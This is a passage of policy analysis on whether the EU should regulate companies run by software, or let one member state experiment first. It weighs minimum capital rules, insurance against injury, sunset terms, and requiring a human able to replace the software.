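Waiting could also be the better policy. Nobody knows how much harm AI-run companies would do, or whether many founders would want one. If one state tried them, the others could study the results, copy what worked and reject the rest. Louis Brandeis, a justice of the US Supreme Court, made the classic case for this in 1932, writing that a single state may "serve as a laboratory" for new policies.

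Minimum capital rules are an example of how EU law can be harder to update than national law. In their defensive reforms after the Centros ruling, national governments tried several replacements for their old requirements. But the EU's minimum for public limited companies is still the figure set in a 1976 directive, even though inflation has removed most of its value. A national parliament can repeal an outdated rule by itself, whereas changing an EU rule takes a new proposal and the approval of both a majority of governments and the European Parliament.

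An early EU rule might also impose the wrong safeguard. A pedestrian injured by a company's delivery robot may gain more from €5 million of compulsory insurance than from a human director with no savings. If one state required insurance and another required a responsible person, comparing their results might show which worked better.

But Brandeis was describing experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". Compulsory recognition removes that condition, because state A's companies could trade in the other 26 member states from their first day. It may also make the experiment less informative. If most of these companies' customers live abroad, complaints will go to foreign courts and consumer agencies, while A's government sees mainly the registrations. The experiment would be much more informative if those authorities pooled their records.

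A recognised company form is also hard to withdraw, especially when the companies using it have no owners. Suppose A's parliament changes its mind after three years. A company with a human owner and a program as director can comply within weeks, because the owner can appoint a person as director. A memberless company has nobody to make that appointment, so parliament would have to order a court or an official to take control, and then decide who receives any money left after the debts are paid. Some memberless companies might first convert into companies of another state that still allowed them.

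Governments have withdrawn legal privileges before. Estonia revoked most of its crypto licences, but an authority could examine those businesses one by one, and their owners were still there to deal with the consequences. When British companies lost their freedom of establishment, their owners in Germany could move the business into a German company, but a memberless company has no owner who could do this.

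State A would not need an EU vote to make its experiment easier to end. It could allow memberless companies for only five years at a time, limit their number and require each to name a liquidator and a recipient for its remaining assets in advance. Once a company's term ended, the other states would no longer have to recognise it. Keeping the experiment within A's borders would be harder, because these companies could claim freedom of establishment.

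The argument for an early EU rule is therefore stronger for memberless companies than for companies that have an owner and software as director. The EU could require every company to keep at least one owner or other person with the power to replace the software, and let member states experiment with other rules. A directive limited to that requirement would not need to address workers' board seats, the issue that has held up EU Inc.
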